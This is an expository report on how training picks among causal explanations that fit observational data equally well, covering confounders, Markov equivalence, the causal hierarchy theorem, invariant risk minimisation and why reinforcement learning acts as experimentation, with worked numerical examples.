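# How training chooses between causal explanations that fit the data equally well

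## What it means for a trained model to be wrong about causes

In machine learning, causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that correlates with an outcome as if it caused the outcome. Most models learn from records such as text, photographs, patient files and logs of people driving. These records show what happened, but rarely what would have happened if someone had intervened. Several causal explanations can therefore fit the same records equally well, even though only some of them correctly predict what happens when someone does intervene.

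### Sun, shorts and ice cream

Suppose half of all days are sunny. A man wears shorts with probability 0.9 on sunny days and 0.1 on other days. He buys an ice cream with probability 0.8 on sunny days and 0.2 on other days, regardless of what he is wearing. Somebody records each day whether he wears shorts and whether he buys an ice cream, but never records the weather.

Over a thousand typical days, he wears shorts on 450 of the 500 sunny ones and 50 of the 500 dull ones. He buys 360 ice creams on those 450 sunny days and 10 on those 50 dull days. That makes 370 ice creams on 500 days in shorts, so P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.74, where the bar means "given that we see". On days without shorts, the probability is 0.26.

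An ice-cream seller reads the diary and tries to increase her sales by giving the man a free pair of shorts every morning, which he always puts on. Half the days are still sunny, so he now buys ice cream with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, written P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5. If she had taken away his shorts instead, the probability would also have been 0.5. Shorts therefore have no effect on whether he buys ice cream, even though the diary shows a gap of 0.48 between days with shorts and days without.

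The weather is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. A causal graph draws this with an arrow from each cause to its effect, here from sun to shorts and from sun to ice cream. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, explain how such a graph breaks a joint probability into one factor per variable, given that variable's direct causes:

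P(sun, shorts, ice cream) = P(sun) × P(shorts | sun) × P(ice cream | sun)

An intervention, do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, which cuts the link between X and its usual causes. Here it removes the arrow from sun to shorts in the graph and the factor P(shorts | sun) from the formula. Summing what remains over the weather gives 0.5. Observing shorts keeps that factor, which is why sunny days make up 90% of the days with shorts.

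A model that outputs 0.74 on seeing shorts is right as a forecast, because nobody who sees only the clothes can predict better. It goes wrong when the seller reads 0.74 as the chance of a sale if she hands out shorts. If she earns 1 per ice cream and a day's shorts cost her 0.1, she expects to make 0.64 a day. She actually makes 0.4 on average, and would have made 0.5 by leaving the man alone. Regret is how much expected reward a policy (a rule for choosing actions) loses compared with the best one, so hers is 0.1.

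Her plan is also a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. Some shifts happen without anyone acting on the variable in question. If the man moves to a town where the sun shines one day in five, P(ice cream | shorts) drops to about 0.62, even though his habits stay the same and the effect of shorts is zero in both towns.

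### What training optimises

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the data, or to raise a reward. Nearly everything that follows involves one of three such objectives.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. Next-word prediction, the basic training of language models, works this way. The probability of a text is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, and training raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The order of this factorisation need not match the order of cause and effect. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a garden, where a factorisation that starts with slippery pavement and works back to rain is adequate for statistics, even though slipperiness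 doesn't cause rain. For the diary, the best possible model assigns probability 0.37 to days with both shorts and ice cream, 0.37 to days with neither, and 0.13 to each kind of mixed day. The training objective doesn't depend on the effect of do(shorts), and researchers dispute whether scale alone can make up for this omission.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict an expert's actions from the expert's observations. The loss is the average error over pairs of observation and action in the demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that distribution shift is inherent to this method, because the expert's actions produce the observations in training and the policy's own actions produce them in use. Its standard illustration is a cloned driver that brakes only once the brake light on its dashboard is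 already on. The paper calls this error causal confusion or causal misidentification.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of rewards in the situations that the policy's own actions bring about, so it comes closer to learning what those actions cause. A program that picks days at random, hands out shorts on them and counts ice creams will arrive at 0.5, because handing out shorts is the intervention. This protects the program from mistakes only about the actions it tries. A program that learns from somebody else's logs has the same problem as one that learns from the diary.

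When several solutions reach the same loss or reward, the one that training finds is determined by inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the data. The network's layout, its starting parameters and the size of the training steps all contribute to this bias. The result is often a shortcut, a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the target in training but fails when conditions change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical classifier that is meant to distinguish cows from camels but learns to distinguish green landscapes from beige ones. It does well when the animals appear in their usual landscapes but misclassifies a cow on a beach.

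### Exact ties, near ties and misleading losses

Such failures include at least three different problems, though people tend to discuss them all as "spurious correlation". A fix for one can be useless against another.

In an exact tie, two causal models give the data the same probability, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. In the diary, for example, shorts might cause the appetite for ice cream, ice cream might cause the wearing of shorts, or something unrecorded might cause both. Each explanation can reproduce the diary's four probabilities exactly. But the seller will get 0.74 if shorts cause the appetite, and 0.5 if either of the other explanations is right.

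The same problem arises with the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that the answer may depend on the reasoning, or it may come straight from the question, with the reasoning only making it look justified. For any pattern of questions, reasoning and answers that the first arrangement generates, some version of the second generates exactly the same pattern. Selecting the examples whose reasoning best predicts the right answer therefore cannot distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

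In a near tie, the data separate the two causal models only through rare examples or a small difference in loss. Suppose the diary also records the weather, and the man wears shorts on sunny days and trousers on dull ones, except on one day in a thousand. If loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, predicting ice cream from the weather gives a loss of 0.5004 per day, and predicting it from the shorts gives 0.5012. Training may still fail to find the right model, even though the data favour it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks that should be easy, in which an object's shape completely determines its label and a planted cue such as colour agrees with the label only most of the time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the parameters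 step by step to lower the loss, still produced classifiers that relied partly on the cue.

A misleading loss is a worse problem. The training loss is then lower for a model that relies on a non-cause than for one that relies on causes alone, as when a symptom predicts a disease better than the disease's own cause does. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y, with random noise of variance σ² added, and Y causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The best linear rule puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect X₂. With σ² = 10, those weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and the mean squared error is 0.91, against 10 for a rule that uses the cause alone. Any sensible training procedure will therefore choose the rule that uses both. But if someone then sets X₂ to a million by hand, Y does not change, and the prediction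 is off by about 900,000.

Whether two models tie depends on what is being compared. Two complete causal models of the original diary, without the weather, have exactly the same loss. But a forecaster of ice cream that uses the shorts has a loss of 0.57, while one that ignores them has a loss of 0.69. The second forecaster scores worse even though it is right that shorts have no effect on ice cream.

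More data of the same kind cannot break an exact tie between two causal explanations. Breaking it requires an intervention, a new kind of data, or outside knowledge about which explanation is plausible. In a near tie, rare cases distinguish the explanations, so training needs more of those cases or more weight on them. Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks trained on balanced images relied less on the planted cue than networks trained on the same images with the majority group duplicated, although duplicating images adds no information.

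When the loss is misleading, more data and better optimisation make the model rely more firmly on the non-cause, so the objective or the inputs have to change. Arjovsky and colleagues propose training on data from several separate environments and looking for a representation of the input for which the same predictor is optimal in all of them. In their example, the rule that uses only X₁ has weight 1 whatever σ² is. The weight on X₂ rises from 0.91 to 0.95 when σ² goes from 10 to 20, and this change identifies X₂ as the non-cause. In practice, the method adds a penalty to the loss whenever rescaling the shared predictor would lower the error in one of the environments.

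The method requires spurious correlations to vary between the training environments while the useful relationships stay the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests the method on text classification, explains this demanding condition. If cows stand on grass equally often in every country that supplies photographs, the method cannot detect that the link between cows and grass is spurious. Even variation may not be enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that in some settings the linear version fails to find the invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments, and performs worse under new conditions than ordinary training does.

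*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes structural failures, where the best-fitting predictor must use spurious features, from underspecification, where many predictors fit about equally well and training returns an arbitrary one. A developer can test for the difference by training the same model repeatedly from different random starting points. A structural failure should produce the same defect every time, whereas underspecified copies should diverge once conditions change. Identical defects don't prove that a failure is structural, however, because a strong enough inductive bias will break a tie the same way on every run. The distinction also affects what it takes to fix the model. Requiring the causal predictor doesn't reduce training performance when predictors tie, but it does when the failure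 is structural, so someone has to agree to accept the reduction.

### Three senses of causal belief

For a neural network, "the model relies on shorts" can be a claim about three different things: what the network does under intervention, what answer it outputs when asked, or what its internal computation represents.

In this report, a network's "causal belief" means what its outputs imply would happen under an intervention, whether or not the network can state this. The seller loses money because of an error in this kind of belief. Decision theorists have made the idea exact for people. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows that if someone's preferences between interventions obey certain axioms, an observer can construct from them a causal model, a set of probabilities and a set of values that together explain the choices. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) gives axioms equivalent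 to the existence of a single causal graph behind the preferences. For example, someone who pays to give away shorts in order to sell ice cream reveals that their causal graph has an arrow from shorts to ice cream. Both results assume coherent preferences, and a network's choices may not be coherent. A network that only forecasts makes no choices, so its causal belief depends partly on how somebody uses the forecast.

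Answers are easy to collect, but only from models that handle language. What a model represents is harder to determine. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) rightly holds that a model tracks something causally only if it represents what happens under the intervention do(X = x), and that representing correlations with X = x is not enough. To look for such a representation, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from the network's internal activity.

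The three can disagree. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports language models whose yes-or-no answers fail to express the direction of causation, even though a probe can recover it. Its controls indicate that the probe is not just picking up words like "cause" in the prompt. Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on the output. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found that inserting a different belief into a model's hidden states at some layers changed its recommendation. In upper layers, the belief was still readable, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation.

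In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a small grid with a key and a locked door, over 3,194 decisions. In three failures they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. Reasoning before acting made the model's actions fit its decoded beliefs better, but the beliefs became harder to decode. A probe identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. Beliefs about where a wall is are simpler than beliefs about what causes what, so causal beliefs are probably no easier to decode and no more consistent with the model's actions.

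However, there is evidence that stated probabilities and stated decisions largely agree in strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases per domain, and tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict the responses. For the most capable models, this number ranked held-out responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. It was much less accurate for weaker models. One of the three domains was forecasting which condition of a social science experiment would score higher, which is nearly a causal question. The decisions were hypothetical, and the study did not examine the models' internals.

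No single kind of evidence covers a model's behaviour, its answers and its representations. A proof about optimal policies constrains how a network behaves under intervention, but not what it could put into words. A questionnaire tests its answers. Probing a small network gives evidence about its representations, and also about its behaviour if the experimenter alters what the probe found and the output changes. The record of a medical model in use gives evidence only about its behaviour, and only under the changes in conditions that happened to occur.

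## Proofs about what observation alone cannot settle

Proofs are the evidence on causal confusion that depends least on which network researchers trained. The proofs below concern a learner that only observes.

### One table, three causal models

Several causal explanations of the shorts diary fit it exactly equally well, and the same tie occurs with any two variables. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) derives this in an appendix, and the derivation is short enough to work through with 100 cases of two yes-or-no variables, A and B.

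| | B = 1 | B = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A = 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model A → B, in which A causes B, needs three numbers: how often A is 1, and how often B is 1 for each value of A. Maximum likelihood sets each to its frequency in the table, so P(A = 1) = 0.4, P(B = 1 | A = 1) = 30/40 = 0.75 and P(B = 1 | A = 0) = 20/60 = 0.33. The model B → A also needs three numbers, and the same rule gives P(B = 1) = 0.5, P(A = 1 | B = 1) = 30/50 = 0.6 and P(A = 1 | B = 0) = 10/50 = 0.2.

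Now take the cases in which both variables are 1. A → B gives them probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and B → A gives them 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The other three cells agree in the same way. If n is the number of cases, nᵢ the number with A = i, nⱼ the number with B = j and nᵢⱼ the number with both, the reason is a cancellation:

(nᵢ/n) × (nᵢⱼ/nᵢ) = nᵢⱼ/n = (nⱼ/n) × (nᵢⱼ/nⱼ)

Both models give every cell its observed frequency, so they have the same log-likelihood on the table, −128.0, and no model can fit better. A held-out test set from the same source doesn't distinguish them, because they assign the same probability to every possible case. A penalty on complexity doesn't either, because both have three free numbers. When Bengio and colleagues trained the two models by gradient descent, one fitted faster, but both ended at the same likelihood.

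There is also a model with no arrow between A and B at all. A hidden variable H is 1 in 40% of cases, A copies H, and B is 1 with probability 0.75 when H is 1 and 0.33 when H is 0. This reproduces the table exactly too. The three models come apart only when somebody intervenes:

| Model | Log-likelihood | Chance of B = 1 after do(A = 1) | Chance of A = 1 after do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | −128.0 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
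| B → A | −128.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hidden common cause | −128.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If A and B share a hidden cause and A also affects B, the table only limits P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) to between 0.3 and 0.9. A was 1 in 40 of the 100 cases, and B was 1 in 30 of those 40. The table doesn't show what B would have been in the other 60 cases if someone had set A to 1. B might have been 1 in none of them, which gives 30/100, or in all of them, which gives 90/100.

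### Which graphs tie

With more variables, observation does determine the direction of some arrows. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables, and with unrestricted probability tables, equivalent graphs fit any data equally well. *Faster Fixed Parameter Tractable Algorithms for Counting Markov Equivalence Classes* (2023) starts from a criterion found by Verma and Pearl. Two graphs without cycles are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are places where two unlinked variables both have arrows into a third.

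For three variables, the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are equivalent. In each, X and Z correlate, but not among cases with the same Y. In the graph X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent, but they correlate among cases with the same Y. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be independent, but if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler probably ran. This pattern appears in observational data, so a learner can use it to infer the direction of both arrows.

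It can do so only under two assumptions. The first, called faithfulness, is that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none comes from effects that happen to cancel. The second is that no relevant variable is hidden.

The number of graphs that fit the data equally well varies enormously. If every pair of variables is linked, every ordering of the variables gives an equivalent graph, so ten variables leave 10! = 3,628,800 candidates. The average is far smaller. The ratio of graphs to equivalence classes levels off at about 3.7 as the number of variables grows, and *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) proves that the expected size of the class stays bounded for a graph drawn uniformly at random. But these figures hold only if there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) shows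 that if either is possible, the expected size grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. Text, photographs and patient files can rarely be assumed to record every common cause, so the exponential result is probably more relevant to models trained on them.

### What "almost always" means in the causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) generalises the problem from graphs to structural causal models. In such a model, each observed variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and background noise, and the noise has a probability distribution. The model determines the answers to questions on three layers. Layer 1 covers what one would observe without intervening, and layer 2 covers what would happen under each intervention. Layer 3 covers counterfactuals, such as whether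 a patient who took an aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it.

For a given true model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every structural causal model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher layer. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, correlations alone would be enough to determine the effect of every intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that such a collapse almost never happens.

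"Almost always" here means that the models for which some layer collapses have zero volume among all models with the same observed variables. Models that agree on all three layers count as one, so each model is a point in a region whose coordinates are finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and volume is measured in that region. If the true model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the region, the probability that some layer collapses is 0.

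According to the theorem, for a typical true model, observation leaves at least one question about interventions unanswered. This doesn't imply that it leaves all such questions unanswered, or that the unanswered one matters to anybody. Nor does the theorem make causal inference impossible. The competing models include every structural causal model with the same observed variables, however odd its hidden causes. Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote that some of the field's best-known results concern modest assumptions under which causal inference is possible.

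If hidden common causes are possible, observational data always, not just almost always, leave the effect of some intervention unsettled. In the 100-case table, the range of possible values for P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) was 0.6 wide because A was 0 in 60% of cases. In general, the range is as wide as the share of cases in which A has a value other than the one being set. It shrinks to a single value only if A has that value in every case, and then the data contain nothing about the effect of setting A to anything else. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reports as an established result that observational data never determine the model when hidden common causes are allowed.

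The exceptions that "almost" allows occur one level up, between experiments and counterfactuals. If X is a fair coin and Y copies it, the results of all possible experiments also determine every counterfactual. Usually, experiments leave some counterfactuals undetermined. In an example that Ibeling and Icard use, Y is 1 when X matches a second, hidden coin and 0 otherwise. Every experiment on X leaves Y at 50:50, as if X had no effect, yet in each individual case a different X would have produced a different Y. Ibeling and Icard prove that no data could verify any assumption that would generally let someone infer counterfactuals from experiments, even if that person already knows the order in which the variables occur.

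### Why a bigger network does not help

A neural network large enough to approximate any function can still fail to find the true causal model, as Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose functions are feedforward networks and whose noise is uniform between 0 and 1. They prove that for every structural causal model over discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it on all three layers of the causal hierarchy (observations, interventions and counterfactuals), so the networks can always express the right model.

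Xia and colleagues also prove that the causal hierarchy theorem holds for neural causal models, which means that matching the observational data almost never guarantees the right answers about interventions. A network that can represent A → B for the 100-case table can also represent B → A or a hidden common cause with the same loss, and a larger network can represent more explanations without ruling any out.

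Their remedy is to restrict the networks to those that respect a given causal graph. An algorithm then decides whether the graph and the data together determine a particular effect, and estimates the effect if they do. But the graph has to come from outside this method. Condensing raw inputs into a few high-level variables does not avoid the problem either, because *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the hierarchy theorem for inferences between a detailed model and its summary.

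### How much information is missing

In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures the shortfall in bits, as the length of the shortest program that takes the complete observational distribution as input and outputs the answers to all questions about single-variable interventions.

The main construction has 2m + 1 yes-or-no variables. One is a fair coin, and m "senders" copy it. Each of the other m, the "receivers", is 1 only if the coin and all the senders wired to it are 1. Any sender may or may not be wired to any receiver, so there are 2^(m²) possible wirings. Someone who only watches sees every variable at 0 half the time and every variable at 1 the other half, whatever the wiring. But setting a sender to 0 forces the receivers wired to it to 0 and leaves the other receivers at 50:50.

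With m = 10, the observed behaviour of the 21 variables can be described in one sentence, but observation leaves out 100 bits of information about what interventions would do. If the wiring is random, a learner that only observes has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of predicting every intervention's effect correctly, however much data it has. If it estimates the probability that a random receiver is 0 after somebody sets a random sender to 0, its error will average at least 0.25. Always answering 0.75 achieves this minimum, since the true probability is 0.5 or 1 with equal chance. Ten experiments, one per sender, determine the whole wiring, provided that each includes enough trials to identify the resulting distribution.

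The variables in the construction are perfect copies of one another, which is extreme compared with ordinary data. Emadi also works out what happens under milder conditions, where the noises are independent and every combination of values has positive probability. For someone who knows the graph, the missing information then shrinks to a constant. For someone who doesn't know it but can assume faithfulness, at most about log₂(n!) bits are missing for n variables. That is 65 bits for 21 variables and about 1,250 for 201 variables, where the wiring construction leaves 10,000 missing. Violations of faithfulness have zero volume for any fixed graph, so anyone who takes the "almost" in the hierarchy theorem seriously should also expect the smaller figures.

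Ambiguity from hidden common causes is harder to dismiss. Emadi constructs models on 2m variables in which observation leaves m bits undetermined even for someone who knows the graph, including which pairs of variables share a hidden cause.

### When an effect predicts better than a cause

The results so far concern explanations that fit the data equally well. The loss can also be misleading, as in a chain X₁ → Y → X₂ like the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' example, but with yes-or-no variables. X₁ is exposure to a virus, Y is infection and X₂ is a test result. X₁ is yes or no with equal probability, Y matches X₁ with probability 0.8, and X₂ matches Y with probability 0.95.

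Without any inputs, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Knowing X₁ reduces it to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. With both inputs there are two situations to average over:

- X₁ and X₂ agree in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of cases. Y then has their common value with probability 0.76/0.77 = 0.987, which leaves 0.10 bits.
- They disagree in the other 23%. Y then matches the test with probability 0.19/0.23 = 0.826, which leaves 0.67 bits.

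The average is 0.77 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.67 = 0.23 bits. These figures are the lowest losses any predictor can reach with those inputs. Over 1,000 cases, the predictor that uses the test leads by about 490 bits of log-likelihood, and the lead grows by about the same amount with each further 1,000 cases.

The best guess is always the test result, even when the inputs disagree, and it is right 95% of the time. If the laboratory mixes up its samples, which sets X₂ at random, the same guess is right half the time. The average loss rises to 1.67 bits, which is worse than answering 50:50 every time. A predictor that uses exposure alone still has 80% accuracy and a loss of 0.72 bits.

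Someone who knew the causal model X₁ → Y → X₂ would avoid this problem. They would make the same forecasts in normal times, by Bayes' rule, but would also know to ignore the test after a mix-up. Training on the forecasting task rewards only the forecasts, and the data can't reveal the causal direction, because the chain is Markov equivalent to its reverse, in which the test result causes the infection.

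A Markov blanket of Y is a set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting Y. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) explains that, under faithfulness, it consists of Y's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group can include variables that are unrelated to Y on their own. For example, a faulty batch of test kits has nothing to do with who is infected, but knowing about it helps predict infection because it offers another explanation for a positive test.

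*Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) presents a theorem by Statnikov and colleagues that a set of variables predicts Y optimally if and only if it is a Markov blanket of Y. The theorem requires a learner that can approximate any conditional distribution and a performance measure that reaches its maximum only when the estimated probabilities are accurate. Log-likelihood is such a measure, but accuracy is not, because in the example the test alone gives 95% accuracy, the same as both inputs together.

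So the best predictor relies on causes alone only in special cases, such as when the inputs include all of Y's direct causes and none of its effects. If a direct cause is missing, the predictor uses a proxy instead, as with the shorts and the sun.

### The ways out and what they cost

One way to break a tie is to assume something about the form of the relationship. In 2006 Shimizu and colleagues proved that unlimited data are enough to identify the causal direction if the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent, non-Gaussian noise. Their method is called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. Suppose A is uniform between 0 and 1, and B is A plus independent noise that is also uniform between 0 and 1. For any value of A, B spreads over a range of width 1. But the spread of A depends on B. If B is 0.1, A lies between 0 and 0.1, while if B is 1, A can be anywhere between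 0 and 1. No model that computes A as a multiple of B plus independent noise can reproduce this. If A and the noise are both Gaussian, the spread of A is the same for every B, and both directions fit the data equally well.

Later work on additive noise models extended the idea to nearly all nonlinear functions, even with Gaussian noise. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016) review these results in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables* and call additive noise a very substantive assumption. Additive noise suits measurement error around a fixed law, but is much less natural for yes-or-no variables like those in the 100-case table. Most of the results also exclude hidden common causes. None of them helps a network trained by maximum likelihood unless somebody builds the assumption into it, because an unrestricted network can represent whatever odd noise the wrong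 direction requires.

Chalupka and colleagues instead assume that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the mechanism that turns cause into effect. They treat both as random draws, with all probability values equally likely beforehand, and compute which direction would more probably have generated the observed table. For two yes-or-no variables the odds in favour of A → B come to

P(B = 1) P(B = 0) / [P(A = 1) P(A = 0)]

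which is 0.25/0.24, or 25 to 24, for the 100-case table. The formula picks the more lopsided variable as the cause, presumably because a random mechanism tends to even things out. It's a weak hint. For yes-or-no variables the classifier is wrong about 40% of the time even when it knows the joint distribution exactly. With ten values per variable its error falls below 0.1%, and it held up well on average when Chalupka and colleagues drew the probabilities from more complicated distributions. But they also note that a suitably adverse choice of those distributions makes it wrong every time.

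Invariant risk minimisation can also help separate causes from non-causes, but it needs labelled environments that differ in the right ways, and no improvement to the algorithm would remove that requirement. In the infection example, hospitals with tests of different quality would show that the test result is not a cause. If the hospitals differ only in how common exposure is, P(Y | X₁, X₂) is the same in all of them, because the exposure rate cancels out. A predictor that relies on the test is then invariant, but a sample mix-up still makes it fail. If the virus is more contagious in one city than in another, even the rule that uses the true cause is not invariant.

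Bengio and colleagues compare how quickly the two models adapt after conditions change, without using information about what changed. Suppose A → B is the truth and P(A = 1) in the 100-case table rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The model A → B has to relearn only that number. In the model B → A, all three numbers are now wrong: P(B = 1) goes from 0.5 to 0.67, P(A = 1 | B = 1) from 0.6 to 0.9, and P(A = 1 | B = 0) from 0.2 to 0.6. In their simulations each variable had ten values, so the correct model had 9 numbers to relearn and the wrong one had 99. Over 10,000 runs the correct model typically adapted faster, and most of the difference appeared within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data both models fitted equally well again, so the evidence lies in the speed of adaptation. This evidence depends on the assumption that a change affects only a few mechanisms. The simulations satisfied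 that assumption by design, because the experimenters changed only the distribution of the cause.

Interventions require weaker assumptions. To choose between A → B and B → A, someone can set A to 1 in fresh cases and count how often B is 1. On average, about 35 cases are enough to bring the odds to 100 to 1, whereas another million observations would not change them. B → A and the hidden common cause both predict a 0.5 probability that B is 1 in this experiment, so distinguishing them requires a second experiment that sets B. A learner that acts carries out some of these experiments itself, but only on the variables its actions affect.

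Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, study how many interventions it takes to be sure that a model predicts the effects of interventions correctly. They first prove that if two models fit the training data perfectly but disagree on some share of the possible interventions, a learner that only observes has an expected error of at least half that share under at least one possible true model. Their procedure starts with a list of all candidate models that fit the data, performs an intervention on which some of them disagree, and removes the models that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no intervention within a set resource limit could separate the remaining models. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining model is then guaranteed to be right about every permitted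 intervention within that limit.

They tried the procedure on images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracks the digits. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks' outputs disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. In general, even deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given resource limit is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

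The guarantee also depends on the initial list of candidate models. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that all the candidates relied on, so certificates covering interventions on that unit could be invalid without any sign of it. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

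## Proofs about learners that act

A reinforcement learner constantly intervenes, because it learns from the results of actions it chose itself. These interventions can distinguish between causal explanations that fit observational data equally well. A short proof shows why this works, and its conditions show where it stops working. For example, they don't cover a model that learned from an expert's actions and then treats its own guesses as evidence.

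### Why trying an action is an experiment

Let O stand for everything the agent uses to choose its action, including any memory of earlier steps, and let U stand for all the causes of reward that it cannot observe. The policy gives each action a probability π(a | o), and a random number generator then draws the action. U can affect that draw only through O, so P(a | o, u) = π(a | o) whatever u is. Bayes' rule gives

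P(u | o, a) = P(a | o, u) P(u | o) / P(a | o) = P(u | o)

Knowing which action the agent took therefore adds nothing to what O already shows about the hidden causes. Averaging over those causes gives

P(r | o, a) = Σᵤ P(r | o, a, u) P(u | o, a) = Σᵤ P(r | o, a, u) P(u | o) = P(r | o, do(a))

The last step holds because setting the action from outside does not change the hidden causes. So the average reward that follows an action in a given situation is the effect of that action.

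Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove the general version, which also covers next states and long-run rewards. The proof requires O to include every direct cause of the action. An agent can reuse data from earlier versions of its own policy, because those versions chose actions based on the same observations. But suppose a delivery robot avoids hills when its battery is low, and its designers later estimate the value of each route from records that omit the battery level. The battery level is then a confounder in the robot's own records, and hills look easier than they are.

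### Learning from someone else's log

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the failure with hockey. Half the players and half the goalkeepers are healthy. A player near the goal shoots exactly when healthy, and a healthy player's shot scores exactly when the goalkeeper is unhealthy. A coach has a log of positions, shots and goals, but not of health. Half of the logged shots from near the goal scored, so the coach expects a shot from there to score with probability 0.5. If the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, half of them are unhealthy and cannot score, so the true probability is 0.25.

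The step P(u | o, a) = P(u | o) fails because only half of the players near the goal are healthy, but all of those who shoot are. The error carries over into longer plans. For a policy of shooting half the time when near the goal, the logged probabilities imply 1/3 of a goal per attack, but the true value is 1/6. A player who learns from their own shots doesn't make this mistake, because they know how healthy they were.

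Many reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Logged data can satisfy this assumption and still be misleading about what actions do. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove that when hidden causes may affect both action and outcome, for every such environment there is another that produces the same logged transitions and average rewards but in which actions have different effects. In their two-state example, the expected reward is 0.82 if the action matches the state and 0.18 if it doesn't. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, the total expected reward is 8.2 for always matching and 1.8 for always mismatching. In the logs, both actions look equally good in both states, and Bareinboim and colleagues derive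 a policy from them that always mismatches.

Logs are safe if they record everything the original actor used. Schulte and Poupart give the example of Go, where the board hides nothing, so AlphaGo's first stage of training on masters' games avoided the problem. If a log records a confounder Z, the analyst can also average over it, as in the calculation with the shorts and the weather:

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(r | a, z) P(z)

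This needs examples of the action at every value of Z. In the hockey log, recording health wouldn't be enough, because unhealthy players never shoot.

### What the agent's experiments leave out

A reinforcement learner intervenes on its actions, but usually not on the features of the world that it responds to. Suppose an agent earns a reward by pressing the correct one of two buttons. In training, the correct button always has a red lamp and is always on the left, so "press the red one" and "press the left one" lead to the same action in every trial. The agent's experiments establish that pressing this button earns the reward. They don't show whether colour or position is the reason, because testing that would require someone to swap the lamps. The two explanations are exactly tied, and more exploration cannot break the tie because the red button is always the left one. The platform game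 CoinRun has the same structure when the coin always lies at the end of the level during training.

If the lamps swap once in a thousand trials, the two rules fit the data almost, but not exactly, equally well. An agent that could swap the lamps itself could run the experiment that tells the rules apart, and even a network that only watched during training might later learn to do so. But the training reward gives no incentive to experiment, because both rules already earn the maximum.

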